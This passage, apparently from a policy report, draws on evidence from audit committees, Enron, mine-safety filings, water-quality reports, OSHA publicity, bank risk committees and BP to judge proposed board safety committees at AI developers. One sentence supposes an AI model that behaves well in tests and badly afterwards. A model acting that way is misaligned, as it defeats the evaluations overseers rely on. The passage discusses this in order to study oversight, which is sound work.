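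This is partly because auditors, under auditing standards, should avoid publishing "original information" about a company. Publishing it is the responsibility of managers and directors. A committee faces no such restriction, since it is part of the company. A safety committee's report could also give readers more new information, because companies currently publish much less about how their directors handle dangerous models than about how they estimate revenue.

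Some evidence suggests that lenders used the new reports. According to Minutti-Meza, Porumb and colleagues found that British companies got less restrictive loan terms after the reform, and that companies whose auditors listed fewer risks did somewhat better. This makes sense because a bank negotiates with each borrower, so it can ask questions and demand a higher interest rate. People who might be harmed by an AI system have no such negotiation in which to use what they read.

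The case of the construction company Carillion shows that listing risks can achieve little. In its report on the 2016 accounts, the auditor KPMG named three key matters: revenue from contracts, revenue from a licensing agreement and the value of goodwill (what Carillion had paid for other businesses beyond the value of their identifiable assets). Alleged irregularities later emerged in these areas. Carillion revealed severe financial problems in 2017 and collapsed in 2018. Investors knew where the risks were, but Minutti-Meza thinks nothing in KPMG's wording would have made them doubt the company's estimates.

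### The result that survives best

The best-supported finding is that companies publish more when a rule requires it, and that few do so otherwise. Reid and colleagues knew of only three companies that had adopted the British reform a year before it became compulsory: Vodafone, British Sky Broadcasting and the fund manager Ashmore. About 470 commercial companies had premium listings at the time. After the rules took effect, according to IFAC, the average auditor's report grew from 757 words to about 2,400 and described four risks of misstatement.

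Unilever allows an even closer comparison because it reports under two sets of rules. For 2019, its auditor's report under the US rules described two critical matters, both about tax. The report under the international rules covered the same two and added three more, on revenue, investments in subsidiaries and intangible assets, as Minutti-Meza points out. Both reports covered the same company and year, so differences in how well Unilever was run cannot explain the gap. This finding is therefore much more reliable than the link between clear mandates and better accounts, which may only reflect the kind of company that chose to write a clear mandate.

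The British studies also provide some evidence against the fear that fuller reports would backfire. The accounting firm BDO had warned that managers might be less open with committees and auditors if their conversations could be published, which is close to what Adams and Ferreira's model predicts. Neither team found that accounts got worse. This is only modest reassurance, because managers could have become more guarded without affecting abnormal accruals in the first year or two.

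Evidence that the committee's own report improves accounts is much weaker. It rests on one disputed result, from a reform that changed the auditor's report at the same time. Judging by these studies, very few AI developers would probably accept an invitation to describe the hard safety questions a committee faced and what it did about them. A requirement would get the descriptions published, but accounting data cannot show whether managers would then take fewer risks.

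## Interviews, experiments and the Enron inquiry: what happens behind the report

Company records cannot show whether a director asked a hard question in a meeting or accepted a vague answer from the chief financial officer. Researchers have tried to find out by interviewing people who attend such meetings and by running experiments on how people behave when they know they will have to explain themselves. After the energy company Enron collapsed, Senate investigators could also subpoena the minutes.

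### What committee members tell interviewers

Beasley, Carcello and colleagues interviewed 42 audit committee members at US public companies for *The Audit Committee Oversight Process* (2009). They looked at six areas of the committees' work after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and asked whether members really monitored managers or only appeared to. Many members tried to monitor financial reporting effectively and avoided joining committees that existed for show, but the researchers found both substantive monitoring and ceremonial action in all six areas.

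When a committee report confirms that members performed any duty, the work could have been ceremonial or substantive, so readers can't skip certain duties as ceremonial and concentrate on the rest. Members' answers also varied with their accounting expertise and with whether they had joined the committee before or after the Act.

In *How U.S. audit committees oversee internal control over financial reporting*, the more substantive examples of oversight are extensive and proactive, while the more ceremonial ones are limited and reactive. A committee that waits for managers to bring it a problem would be closer to the ceremonial end. The committees studied also spent little of their time on controls over revenue, although revenue is a common subject of accounting fraud. Oddly, members who were certified public accountants tended to oversee controls less. Perhaps they knew which controls they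 could safely ignore, or had a stricter idea of what counts as oversight.

Members do admit to weaknesses. According to NC State's summary of a 2009 article in *Financial Executive*, they thought their oversight was least effective on information technology, fraud, the financial crisis and the significant risks facing the company, and that the information they received on these subjects was poor. Dangerous AI models are more like these subjects than like the annual accounts, which arrive in a standard format after an outside firm has checked them.

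People flatter themselves in interviews. Few directors will tell a professor that they approve whatever the chief executive wants, and directors who defer this way may be less likely to agree to an interview. The 2009 interviews therefore probably understate how much oversight is ceremonial, and members' admissions deserve more weight than their claims of diligence. Interviews also can't show whether the committees that described better habits had better accounts.

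The regular evaluations meant to help boards catch weak committees can also become ceremonial. *The Governance Committee Process for U.S. Publicly Traded Firms*, another interview study, identifies four threats to the work of committees that try to improve the board itself: a chair who isn't committed to it, heavy involvement by the chief executive, a large role for lawyers who fear litigation, and a board culture that doesn't support rigorous evaluation. Even if a charter requires a yearly self-evaluation, as the New York Stock Exchange does for audit committees, a lawyer may advise the directors not to write down anything unflattering.

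### Written authority, diligence and powerful executives

DeZoort, Hermanson and colleagues (2002) reviewed the research on audit committees and treated authority and diligence as separate parts of a committee's effectiveness. A charter mainly provides authority. Kalbers and Fogarty (1993) had studied how much this matters, using questionnaires that covered several kinds of power besides the formal mandate. They found that written authority helped, but so did visible support from top management and the diligence of the members. Respondents who thought well of a committee may have rated everything about it highly, so the questionnaires can't cleanly separate these influences.

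Some of a committee's influence does not appear in its documents. In a case study, *Audit committee effectiveness*, Turley and Zaman (2007) drew attention to the informal processes around an audit committee and to its effect on who has power within the company. They suggest that a committee may have its greatest impact in non-routine situations. If so, the number of scheduled meetings is a poor measure of a safety committee. A phone call between its chair and a worried researcher could matter more than a year of quarterly presentations, and the annual report would probably not mention it.

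Auditors may be better witnesses than directors because they see many committees and have less reason to praise them. Cohen, Krishnamoorthy and Wright interviewed auditors before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, for a study published in 2002, and again after it, for one published in 2010. In the first study, auditors often described committees as weak and said managers had the most influence over how companies were governed. In the second, they thought committees had become much more active, expert and powerful. But managers still had a lot of influence over the choice of auditor, even though the Act had given that choice to the committee, and committees often played little part in settling disputes between auditors and managers.

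The change suggests that giving committees legal powers did some good, although auditors also had an interest in saying that the system had improved after the scandals. The remaining gap is just as relevant to safety committees, because if managers can keep choosing the auditor despite a federal law, they can probably keep control of decisions that only a charter assigns to directors.

Lisic, Neal, Zhang and Zhang found a similar limit in a statistical study published in 2016. Where the chief executive had little power, companies whose audit committees had more financial expertise also had fewer weaknesses in their internal controls. This advantage shrank as the chief executive's power grew, and disappeared when that power was high. Other differences between companies with strong and weak chief executives could explain the result, but it still casts doubt on judging a committee by its members'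 biographies. OpenAI's chief executive has survived an attempt by the board to dismiss him, so expertise may count for less there than at an ordinary company.

### What experiments show about having to explain oneself

In a typical experiment on accountability, psychologists give everyone the same problem and tell a random half of the participants that they will have to justify their answers. Because the split is random, any consistent difference between the groups is due to the instruction. This is a big advantage over studies of company records.

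Lerner and Tetlock reviewed these experiments in 1999, in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, and found that having to justify oneself often doesn't improve judgement. People tend to shift towards their audience's view if they know it, and to look for arguments in their own defence if they have already committed themselves. Accountability is most likely to produce careful, self-critical thinking when it meets several conditions at once, and an annual report by a safety committee would meet only some of them.

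| Condition | Would an annual safety committee report meet it? |
| --- | --- |
| People know they will have to explain themselves before they form an opinion | Yes, if publication is compulsory |
| They don't know what the audience wants to hear | Doubtful, since shareholders usually want releases |
| The audience cares about accuracy | Partly; some readers will mainly care about the share price |
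| The audience cares about how people decided, and not only about the outcome | Possibly, but probably not after a disaster |
| The audience is reasonably well informed | Rarely, outside a specialist regulator or other researchers |
| The audience has a legitimate reason to ask | Yes for shareholders and regulators; companies may dispute it for others |

The first condition is a good argument for compulsory reports. If a company can wait until the year is over to decide whether to publish a report on it, its directors may make decisions without expecting to explain them and write a defence afterwards. The second condition fits Prat's model, in which experts conform when outsiders can see their decisions. A safety committee that reports only to shareholders knows fairly well which decisions the shareholders will like.

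The experiments concern the reasons people give for a judgement. The standard audit committee report is all about process but contains no such reasons, so the fourth condition does not support it.

Disclosure can also make behaviour worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked students to estimate the value of coins in a jar, with advice from other students who could inspect the jar more closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were accurate, and others when they were high. Advisers who benefited from high estimates exaggerated, and they exaggerated more when the experimenters disclosed this incentive to the estimators. The estimators discounted the advice too little, so disclosure left them worse off.

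Advisers may have exaggerated because they expected their advice to be discounted, or they may have felt freer to mislead someone who had been warned. Both explanations could apply to a safety committee that discloses its members' company stock in a report and then assures readers that the latest model is safe. Readers would need to know how much to discount that assurance, and they have even less information to judge by than the students did.

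The parallel is limited. The experimenters disclosed a conflict of interest, whereas a committee's report discloses what the committee did. The students were also strangers playing for small sums, while a director has a reputation that might make him or her more careful. Experiments on accountability generally have this weakness. Someone who challenges an imaginary chief financial officer doesn't have to face him again next quarter or risk losing a well-paid board seat. Experiments can show that expecting to explain a decision changes how people think, but not whether the effect lasts through years of friendly contact with the managers a director oversees.

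### Enron's audit committee on paper

Enron was the seventh-largest listed company in the United States when it went bankrupt on 2 December 2001. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations had a level of access to Enron's board that few academics ever get to any board. Its report, *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002), draws on more than a million pages of subpoenaed documents, a public hearing and interviews with 13 directors, each lasting three to eight hours.

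The members of Enron's audit committee had excellent credentials. The chair, Robert Jaedicke, was an emeritus professor of accounting and a former dean of Stanford's business school. According to the company's *Schedule 14A*, a proxy statement drafted in 2001, Lord Wakeham had managed a large accountancy practice before serving in the British cabinet, and Wendy Gramm had chaired the federal commission that regulates commodity futures. The Senate investigators thought only one of the six members had limited familiarity with complex accounting.

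The members' independence was weaker than their expertise. Enron paid Wakeham $72,000 for consulting in 2000, on top of his director's fees. That is below the New York Stock Exchange's current general limit of $120,000, but Sarbanes-Oxley now bars audit committee members from taking any consulting fees.

In testimony carried by CNN (2002), Jaedicke told Congress that the committee had started initiatives in 1999 to make sure it followed best practice. He said the committee worked with Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, to comply with the recommendations of the SEC, the stock exchange and the Blue Ribbon Committee. This led to a new charter, which the committee finalised in February 2001 and the full board approved.

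The charter was demanding. It required the committee to ensure the auditor's independence, discuss the quality of Enron's accounting principles with the auditor, and approve major accounting choices. The committee also had to determine whether internal controls gave reasonable assurance that the published accounts were fairly presented. Two years earlier, the SEC had declined to make audit committees state a similar judgement in public.

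Enron's *Audit and Compliance Committee Meeting* (2001), the papers for one of the committee's last meetings before the bankruptcy, even includes a calendar of its duties. The calendar set months for reviewing the charter, discussing the auditor's independence, preparing the report to shareholders and checking how directors and officers used the company aircraft. A report confirming each duty in the charter would give readers more information than the SEC's four standard statements. But Enron's committee could probably have truthfully confirmed most of these duties, so such a report would not have exposed the committee's main failings.

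### What Andersen told the committee

On 7 February 1999 the committee met in London. Andersen gave the members a one-page list of four accounting issues, with the risks of each rated high, medium or low. Every issue had at least one "high" rating. David Duncan, who led the audit, had written in his notes that many of Enron's practices "push limits" and that others might take a different view of them.

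A lawyer for another Andersen partner confirmed that Duncan had discussed this with the committee and that the auditors had described some practices as "at the edge". Nobody on the committee objected or asked for a second opinion, and Andersen didn't recommend any change. Andersen gave similar briefings once or twice a year until 2001.

Jaedicke testified that Duncan had called the transactions complex and said they required careful judgement, but he didn't recall hearing that they pushed limits. He said Andersen usually expressed comfort even when managers had left the room. Andersen was on trial at the time of the hearing and had good reason to exaggerate its warnings, while the directors had good reason to play them down. The page of ratings is better evidence than either side's memory, because Andersen wrote it before anyone knew the outcome. It shows that the committee had been warned,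 though perhaps not how forcefully.

Andersen was certainly less frank with Enron's audit committee than it was in private. It put Enron in its "maximum" risk category in 1999 and 2000. On 5 February 2001, 14 of its senior partners met to decide whether to keep Enron as a client. They discussed the conflicts of interest of Enron's chief financial officer at length and decided to keep the client. A week later Andersen made another presentation to the committee, whose members said they never learned of the firm's private doubts.

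The charter required the committee to ensure Andersen's independence, and the committee's main method was to ask Andersen. Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for consulting. At the hearing, Senator Susan Collins asked Jaedicke whether he had ever known an auditor to admit being too close to management. He said no, and that auditors who did so "would not last very long".

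Members could have learned more by calling Andersen, the company's auditor, between meetings. Jaedicke had chaired the committee for more than ten years and rarely had contact with Andersen outside official meetings. None of the other members interviewed had ever contacted anyone at Andersen about Enron between meetings. The committee had formal access to its auditor but almost none of the informal contact that Turley and Zaman think is important.

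### How long it met and what it missed

In 1999 Enron's board let Andrew Fastow, the chief financial officer, set up and run investment partnerships, known as LJM, that did business with Enron. This needed a waiver from the company's code of conduct because Fastow would be on both sides of each deal. The partnerships bought assets from Enron and helped it report higher profits and lower debts. The directors relied on several controls to keep the deals fair, including a yearly review by the audit committee.

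| | February 2000 | February 2001 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deals to review | 8 | 12 |
| What the committee received | One page | Two pages |
| Time spent | 15 to 30 minutes | 15 to 30 minutes |
| Average time for each deal | About 2 to 4 minutes | About 1 to 2½ minutes |
| Approval sheets the members asked to see | None | None |

*The average times are calculated from the other figures.*

Each deal had a name, an approximate value and a very short description, no more than ten words in 2000. Enron's managers were supposed to record the important details on approval sheets, which were usually only a few pages long. Some deals had no sheets, and others lacked the required signatures. A member who asked for the sheets for all twelve deals in 2001 might have discovered this within an afternoon. The second review took place on 12 February 2001, the date on the new charter.

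The list for 2001 also included "Raptors I, II, III, IV". The Raptors were entities that were supposed to compensate Enron if some of its investments lost value, but their main asset was a claim on Enron's own stock. They would be least able to pay when Enron was in trouble and most needed the money. The directors later insisted that they had known about only three Raptors, though the list they were given named all four.

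The committee's ordinary meetings were also short for a company this complicated. According to the draft minutes in the committee's papers, members heard about six subjects in 45 minutes at the meeting on 13 August 2001: the second quarter's results, the company's reserves, internal controls, Andersen's independence, a new accounting rule and market risk. Eleven people from Enron, including Jeffrey Skilling, the chief executive, were in the room when Duncan assured the committee that Andersen was independent.

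The managers then left, and the committee spent 15 minutes alone with Andersen. Nobody took minutes of that conversation. Skilling resigned the next day.

Sherron Watkins, an Enron executive, wrote to the chairman, Kenneth Lay, on 15 August that she feared a wave of accounting scandals, and singled out the Raptors. The audit committee discussed her letter on 8 October without seeing it. Enron's *Minutes, Meeting of the Audit and Compliance Committee* (2001) record that Lay was present. Enron's officers told the directors that the letter came from an anonymous employee, and the company's outside lawyers said that their preliminary inquiry had found nothing worth pursuing. No director asked who had written it. The papers for the same meeting listed a $711 million loss from closing the Raptors under the heading "Loss on Investing Activities". Most of the directors interviewed said that they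 had left that week's board meeting, eight weeks before Enron went bankrupt, believing the company was on track.

Enron's directors said they couldn't be blamed for problems that managers and auditors had hidden. The investigators accepted this for some important facts, such as Andersen's private doubts and the contents of Watkins's letter, but concluded that the directors had known enough to ask for more. The audit committee's record mostly supports the investigators, since its members had received the risk ratings and the lists of deals. Adams and Ferreira's theory that executives hide things from strict boards explains little here, because this board was friendly and executives still withheld a great deal from it.

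The investigation has its own weaknesses. The senators knew that Enron had collapsed, which made it easy to pick out more than a dozen warning signs from three years of presentations. The same lawyer represented all 13 directors, and Duncan did not make himself available to explain his notes. Above all, nobody subpoenaed the minutes of similar companies that survived. Plenty of other audit committees may have spent 15 minutes on a list of deals and been lucky enough to have an honest chief financial officer. The case shows that an expert committee with a detailed charter and a full calendar can miss a disaster even when some of the evidence is in its own papers, but it can't show how often a good charter fails or that longer meetings would have saved Enron.

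In July 2002 the subcommittee recommended, among other things, that stock exchanges require a written charter obliging the audit committee to oversee the company's accounts and to hire and fire the auditor. Enron's audit committee already had a written duty to review the accounts. Power over the auditor was the more significant change, and Congress included it in Sarbanes-Oxley later that month.

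## Measured effects of safety disclosure and risk committees in mines, utilities, workplaces and banks

Enron's audit committee oversaw financial accounts rather than physical safety. Economists have also studied the effects of publishing safety records, by counting violations and injuries before and after regulators or companies released them. Large US banks have had to set up board risk committees, which are probably the existing committees most similar to an AI developer's safety committee.

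### Mine-safety records in company filings

In April 2010 a disaster at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. One of the state's senators, Jay Rockefeller, responded by adding a section on mines to the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mostly about finance. Any company that owns a US mine and files reports with the SEC must list its mines' serious safety citations, proposed fines and deaths in its quarterly and annual reports. US companies must also report an inspector's "imminent danger" order in a separate filing within four business days.

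All of this was already public. The Mine Safety and Health Administration, the federal agency that inspects mines, had been posting its inspection results on its website since 2000, usually within a day. But few people visited the site, and it listed results by mine, often under a subsidiary's name, so it took some work to find out how safe a parent company's mines were.

*The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) compared the mines of 151 companies covered by the rule with mines whose owners did not file with the SEC. Both groups were subject to the same safety law and the same inspectors. After the rule took effect, citations per hour of inspection fell 11% at the covered mines relative to the others. Injuries that killed someone, caused a permanent disability or kept a miner off work for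 at least a week fell 13%. At the average rate for these mines, that is roughly one fewer such injury a year for every 500 full-time workers. The journal version, *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (2017), reaches the same conclusions.

The records were already public, and the rule only moved the facts from an obscure website into documents that executives certify and analysts read, so the improvement can't have come from releasing secret information. A safety committee's report might therefore do some good even if a diligent reader could find everything in it elsewhere, provided it put comparable facts in front of people who would act on them.

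Alongside this improvement, covered coal mines produced 7.1% less coal per hour worked, relative to the others. Christensen and colleagues estimate that this raised labour costs by about 0.9% of revenue. The drop in productivity is some evidence that managers changed how the mines operated, since purely ceremonial changes would be unlikely to have slowed production.

Minor citations also fell at companies that had to publish their serious citations. They should have risen if inspectors had gone easier on these companies by downgrading serious violations to minor ones, which companies don't have to disclose.

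A harder problem is that the disaster itself probably frightened mine owners. According to *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining*, accident rates at mines in the same state fall by 18% to 80% in the second year after a disaster, so even a small difference in how the two groups reacted could produce a misleading result. Christensen and colleagues therefore looked at 2006, when another fatal accident led to a law that covered all mines. The two groups responded similarly, which is reassuring, but this is a single earlier case.

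Investors may have provided part of the pressure. When danger orders appeared only on the agency's website, share prices did not noticeably react. Once companies had to announce the orders, share prices fell by an average of 0.7% over five days, and by about 2% over two days for a company's first announcement. Mutual funds also reduced their holdings, especially funds that advertised socially responsible investment. Some of the share-price results met only the loosest usual standard of statistical significance. Investors can apply this kind of pressure only to companies with publicly traded shares.

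The rule departs from normal SEC practice by requiring companies to report the citations even if no investor would consider them important. The SEC now appears to be reviewing Regulation S-K for immaterial requirements to remove, which could include this one.

### Annual reports on drinking water

Since 1999, US water suppliers that serve communities year-round have had to produce an annual report for their customers listing the contaminants they detected, even at legal levels, and any violations of drinking-water standards. Suppliers serving at least 10,000 people had to mail the report to households, while smaller ones could publish it locally or, in some cases, just provide it on request.

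In *The impacts of the "right to know"*, Bennear and Olmstead (2008) studied 517 drinking water suppliers in Massachusetts between 1990 and 2003. Large suppliers averaged about one violation every two years before a rule required them to mail customers a report on water quality. The requirement reduced their violations by 30% to 44%, and their more severe health violations by 40% to 57%.

Bennear and Olmstead suggested in a later commentary, *Information Disclosure and Drinking Water Quality*, that suppliers had feared a political reaction. Customers could not easily switch to another supplier. The suppliers already reported violations to the state, so they should have learned nothing from compiling the same facts for customers.

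Their next study, *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?* (Baker, Bennear and Olmstead, 2023), complicated this explanation. It used records from 46,900 suppliers across the country. The basic requirement to publish a report cut health-based violations by about a third, and the effect lasted for all four years observed. But mailing the report had no consistent extra effect. Suppliers also responded about equally whether their customers were rich or poor, or mostly Democrats or Republicans, which would be surprising if they were responding to political pressure.

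Baker and colleagues now think the most likely explanation is that compiling the report led suppliers to learn and improve their procedures. They had no data on those procedures and inferred this because the other explanations failed. If they are right, a report can be useful even when almost nobody reads it. Writing reports might also help safety committees for this reason, but a water supplier has to review its own violations to write its report, and a committee that only has to list its meetings won't learn much from doing so.

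The national result has weaknesses too. In one version of the analysis, the effect disappeared when the researchers left out the 4,147 suppliers serving more than 10,000 people, so it may come mainly from those suppliers. Federal auditors estimated that states correctly reported only 76% of health-based violations to the national database. Earlier research found that some suppliers avoided violations by taking extra samples, which can keep the share that test positive for bacteria under the legal limit. Baker and colleagues could not check for this nationally.

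The wording of the reports is a separate problem, because the text around required figures can make them sound harmless. In *EPA's New Rules for Drinking Water Right-to-Know Reporting Are a 'Mixed Bag'*, the environmental group NRDC complains that the EPA's revised rules do not explicitly prohibit false or misleading information in drinking water reports.

### Press releases about workplace violations

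In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects most other US workplaces, began issuing a press release whenever violations led to a fine above a threshold of at least $40,000. It sent the releases to local media and industry publications, according to *‘Regulation by Shaming’*, an article in the trade magazine Safety+Health that also gives the threshold.

A fixed threshold for press releases helps researchers measure the effect of publicity. A factory fined $41,000 probably isn't much more dangerous than one fined $39,000, but only the first gets a press release. If other workplaces improve more after the larger fine, the publicity is the likely cause. Johnson (2020) used this threshold in *Regulation by Shaming* and found that other workplaces complied substantially better and had fewer injuries after a press release. He estimates that OSHA would have needed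 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as a single press release did.

Most of the benefit may come from companies that were never named. An employer that reads about a competitor's fine may fix its own machines to avoid the same publicity. Johnson's evidence suggests employers were mainly trying to avoid costly responses from their workers. According to the American Economic Association's summary of his study, weaker unions and struggling local newspapers could reduce the effect.

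AI researchers are hard to replace, so a developer might care even more about how its staff would react to bad publicity. But many researchers own shares that would lose value if a release were delayed. At OpenAI in 2023, employees used their power to bring back a chief executive the board had dismissed, not to demand more caution.

### Counted violations and described duties

In all these cases, readers learned about violations of existing rules. In a safety committee's report, directors would normally describe their own work, as they do in an audit committee's report.

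| Document | What readers learn | Who establishes it | How to make it look better |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mine owner's filing | Citations, fines and deaths | Mostly federal inspectors | Break fewer rules, or dispute citations |
| Water supplier's report | Contaminants and violations | The supplier's tests, judged against federal standards | Clean the water, or take extra samples |
| OSHA press release | Violations and a large fine | Federal inspectors | Break fewer rules |
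| US audit committee report | Four procedural steps | The committee | Take the steps |
| Safety committee report on duties performed | Meetings, reviews and other duties | The committee | Do the duties, or describe them more generously |

The last column shows most of the reason why success with safety records doesn't establish that committee reports work. A mine owner who wants fewer citations next year can try arguing with inspectors, but will probably also have to make the mine safer. A committee can make its report sound better by replacing "discussed" with "thoroughly reviewed". Readers can also compare a mine's citation rate with another mine's or with its own rate last year, but there is no obvious way to rank two committees that both say they reviewed the risks of a new model.

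Researchers could also check the mine and workplace results against something other than the published record. Mine owners did not have to include non-fatal injuries in their filings, but these injuries fell along with citations. If companies had only improved their paperwork, miners should have kept getting hurt at the same rate. Researchers have no comparable second measure for checking a report on committee duties.

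An AI developer could borrow from the mining rule by publishing a list of its safety incidents next to the committee's account of what it did about each one. California requires large developers to report serious incidents to the state, so they would already have much of the list. But the state has no inspectors who regularly visit developers to look for incidents. Companies find most incidents themselves, and a company that monitors its models carefully will find more than a careless one. Publishing only the total could make the more careful company look worse, unless outsiders also checked how hard each company had looked.

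### Risk committees at banks

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act required publicly traded bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks) with more than $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee. Congress raised the threshold to $50 billion in 2018. The Federal Reserve's Regulation YY requires the committee to have a written charter approved by the board. The committee must also meet at least quarterly, keep full records of its proceedings and include someone with experience managing risk at a large company.

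These rules do not require the committee to publish a report on how it carried out its charter. Bank supervisors can read its minutes instead, so the committee answers to people who are better informed than most shareholders would be. Banks are therefore a test of compulsory committees with written charters and confidential supervision, but no public report.

*Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* (Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues, 2026) found that banks did not become less risky after setting up a risk committee to comply with the law. Of the 61 banks in its sample that were above the $10 billion threshold in 2006, 24 already had a risk committee, and those 24 did not have lower risk or better returns than the others during the crisis in 2007 and 2008. The paper also discusses a 2024 study by Balasubramanyan and colleagues, which likewise found that the legal requirement did not reduce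 risk.

Banks that had chosen to have a committee before the law had smaller share price falls on their worst days, although their share prices were more volatile overall. Those whose committees had more expertise in risk also had fewer bad loans and earned their shareholders better returns for the risk they took. In a 2021 draft, Stulz and colleagues said only that setting up a committee does not reduce risk on average, so the more favourable finding about voluntary committees was added later.

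Stulz and colleagues argue that a good risk committee's job is to make sure that the bank measures its risks reliably and gets paid enough for taking them. This need not reduce risk, because a board that trusts its measurements may sensibly decide to take more. In their view, simple banks without a committee mostly didn't need one, so forcing them to have one achieved little.

This defence of the committees is reasonable, but its standard is whether shareholders earn enough for the risk they bear, which is not much comfort if the danger is an AI catastrophe. A developer could meet that standard while exposing millions of people to a risk they are not paid to bear. A safety committee that gave managers more confidence in their tests might also lead the company to release more dangerous models.

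Stulz and colleagues interviewed the chairs of 14 banks' risk committees, each for more than an hour. The chairs described active oversight and direct contact with senior risk managers, and the researchers concluded that the committees were not rubber stamps. As with the audit committee interviews, directors have an obvious reason to describe their own oversight favorably. Stulz and colleagues disclose in an earlier version of the paper that one of them chairs a bank's board and another consults for financial institutions.

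The chairs' complaints are more informative. They said compulsory regulatory work took up much of their agendas and left less time for monitoring. A safety committee that had 40 duties in its charter and had to confirm each one in a public report could easily have the same problem. The directors would make sure to finish the list, but might not get to a new danger that wasn't on it.

### Powerful risk managers

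A more encouraging result comes from Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*. They scored 72 large US bank holding companies on the strength of their risk management, using six facts from company records:

- whether the bank had a chief risk officer responsible for the whole company;
- whether that person was an executive officer;
- whether he or she was among the five best-paid executives;
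- how his or her pay compared with the chief executive's;
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had experience in banking or finance;
- whether that committee met more often than the average one.

In 2007 and 2008, banks with higher scores before the crisis had smaller losses on their shares' worst days, fewer bad loans and better returns. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year was also associated with lower risk the next.

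Ellul and Yerramilli's result doesn't really contradict that of Stulz and colleagues, who looked at whether a board committee existed. Ellul and Yerramilli's score combines six facts, of which four are about a manager, two are about how experienced and active the committee was, and none is about the charter. The score can't isolate the committee's contribution, but the result is consistent with the idea that a bank is safer when someone inside it is senior enough to say no to a trader.

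Cautious banks may also choose both safer investments and stronger risk managers, without one causing the other. Ellul and Yerramilli accept this possibility. They found that the banks hit hardest by the 1998 Russian financial crisis still had weaker risk management over the next decade, which suggests that a bank's attitude to risk is hard to change. Further tests suggested that shifts in banks' appetite for risk could not explain the whole relationship. The evidence on voluntary risk committees has the same weakness. The disappointing result for compulsory committees is somewhat more trustworthy than the encouraging results because it largely avoids this problem.

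Job titles alone clearly weren't enough. Only 40% of the banks had a chief risk officer in 1994, and all of them had one by 2008, the year of the worst banking crisis in decades. These officers' pay and rank varied much more. It would therefore help to know whether the person in charge of safety at an AI developer is among its most senior executives and can bring bad news to the committee without the chief executive's permission. A charter can provide for that access, but it can't give a junior manager power within the company.

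### From frequent accidents to rare disasters

Even a large fall in ordinary accidents doesn't show that a disaster has become less likely. Covered mines had 13% fewer serious injuries, but mining disasters are so rare that Christensen and colleagues could not have detected a similar fall in them. The precautions also differ, since machine guards prevent crushed fingers but preventing an explosion depends more on ventilation and gas monitoring. Some citations concern hazards that could kill many people at once, so fewer citations may mean somewhat less danger of a disaster, but the overall citation rate doesn't show how much less.

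Publishing data on one kind of harm could draw attention away from another. In water supply, the chemicals that kill bacteria can leave by-products that may cause cancer. Customers notice bacterial contamination because it makes people ill quickly, whereas the cancer risk builds up slowly. Baker and colleagues tested whether suppliers had cut bacterial violations in ways that increased by-product violations, and found no sign of it. However, by-product violations were so rare that a modest increase would have been hard to detect, and suppliers did not yet face limits on several by-products.

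AI developers could face the same temptation. If a committee had to publish the number of harmful answers that users reported, the company would see the figure every month and could lower it with better filters. Those filters might do nothing about a model that helps someone make a biological weapon once, or one that behaves well in tests and badly afterwards. Developers also cannot learn to prevent a catastrophe the way water suppliers could learn from regular violations, by checking whether each change had worked.

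The bank studies measure "tail risk", which here means a bank's average share-price fall on the worst 5% of trading days, or about 13 days every year. They are therefore less relevant to rare disasters than the term suggests. In the 2008 crisis, which was a truly rare event, merely having a risk committee made no measurable difference, but banks with stronger risk management did better. That evidence comes from a single crisis, in which government rescues protected some banks from the full consequences of their mistakes.

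## Companies that had safety committees before or between disasters

Disasters are too rare for good statistics, but they are unusually well documented because investigators and litigants can obtain papers that companies normally keep private. BP, Massey Energy and the Californian utility PG&E each had a board committee responsible for safety before a disaster killed people. Boeing had no such committee before two of its aircraft crashed. It then set one up, and later had another serious failure.

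### What managers told BP's committee before Texas City

On 23 March 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured more than 170. The US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates industrial accidents, urged BP to commission an independent review. BP appointed a panel of 11 people led by James Baker, a former secretary of state, and paid for their work. *Statement from Carolyn W. Merritt, Chairman and CEO, U.S. Chemical Safety Board* called the review thorough, independent and credible, although BP's funding could have made the panel too lenient.

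*The Report of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel* (Baker, Bowman and colleagues, 2007), usually known as the Baker Panel's report, distinguishes personal safety (preventing falls and vehicle accidents) from process safety (preventing leaks, fires and explosions).

A committee of BP's board received an annual report on health, safety and the environment. At the time, the committee's name mentioned the environment and ethics but not safety. BP later renamed it the Safety, Ethics and Environment Assurance Committee. The Baker Panel read the reports for 1999 to 2005 and found plenty of warnings in them, alongside figures that made safety appear to be improving.

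| Report for | Warning | Reassurance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2000 | Three serious incidents at the Grangemouth complex in Scotland | Injuries causing time off work down 17% |
| 2001 | A major outage at Texas City linked to the condition of the plant; equipment failure "remains a high risk issue" | Safety performance in the top quarter of the industry |
| 2002 | No division had completed all the actions from its own incident investigations | Injuries causing time off work down 20% |
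| 2003 | A fire at Texas City; uneven use of the company's process safety standard | Injury rate improved by 16% |
| 2004 | "No material improvement" in widespread tolerance of breaches of basic safety rules | Injury rate improved by 6% |

The committee therefore knew that Texas City had problems and that process safety was a major risk. (The report for 2004 may have come too late to help, since managers presumably wrote it in early 2005.) But the figures in the right-hand column mostly measured personal safety. According to the panel, BP wrongly took falling injury rates as a sign that process safety was acceptable.

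Managers also dropped a promise, apparently without the committee noticing. In the report for 2002, they said they would start monitoring overdue equipment inspections and leaks of hazardous material, both useful signs of process safety. Later reports discussed neither. Between 2002 and 2004, overdue inspections increased at BP's Whiting refinery in Indiana, and leaks rose at its refinery in Toledo, Ohio.

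The committee could not have spotted this from the papers it received. Each refinery manager reported to the refining business, which reported to a larger division, which reported to the chief executive, whose staff prepared a summary for the committee. From the division upward, no report showed the refineries' figures separately.

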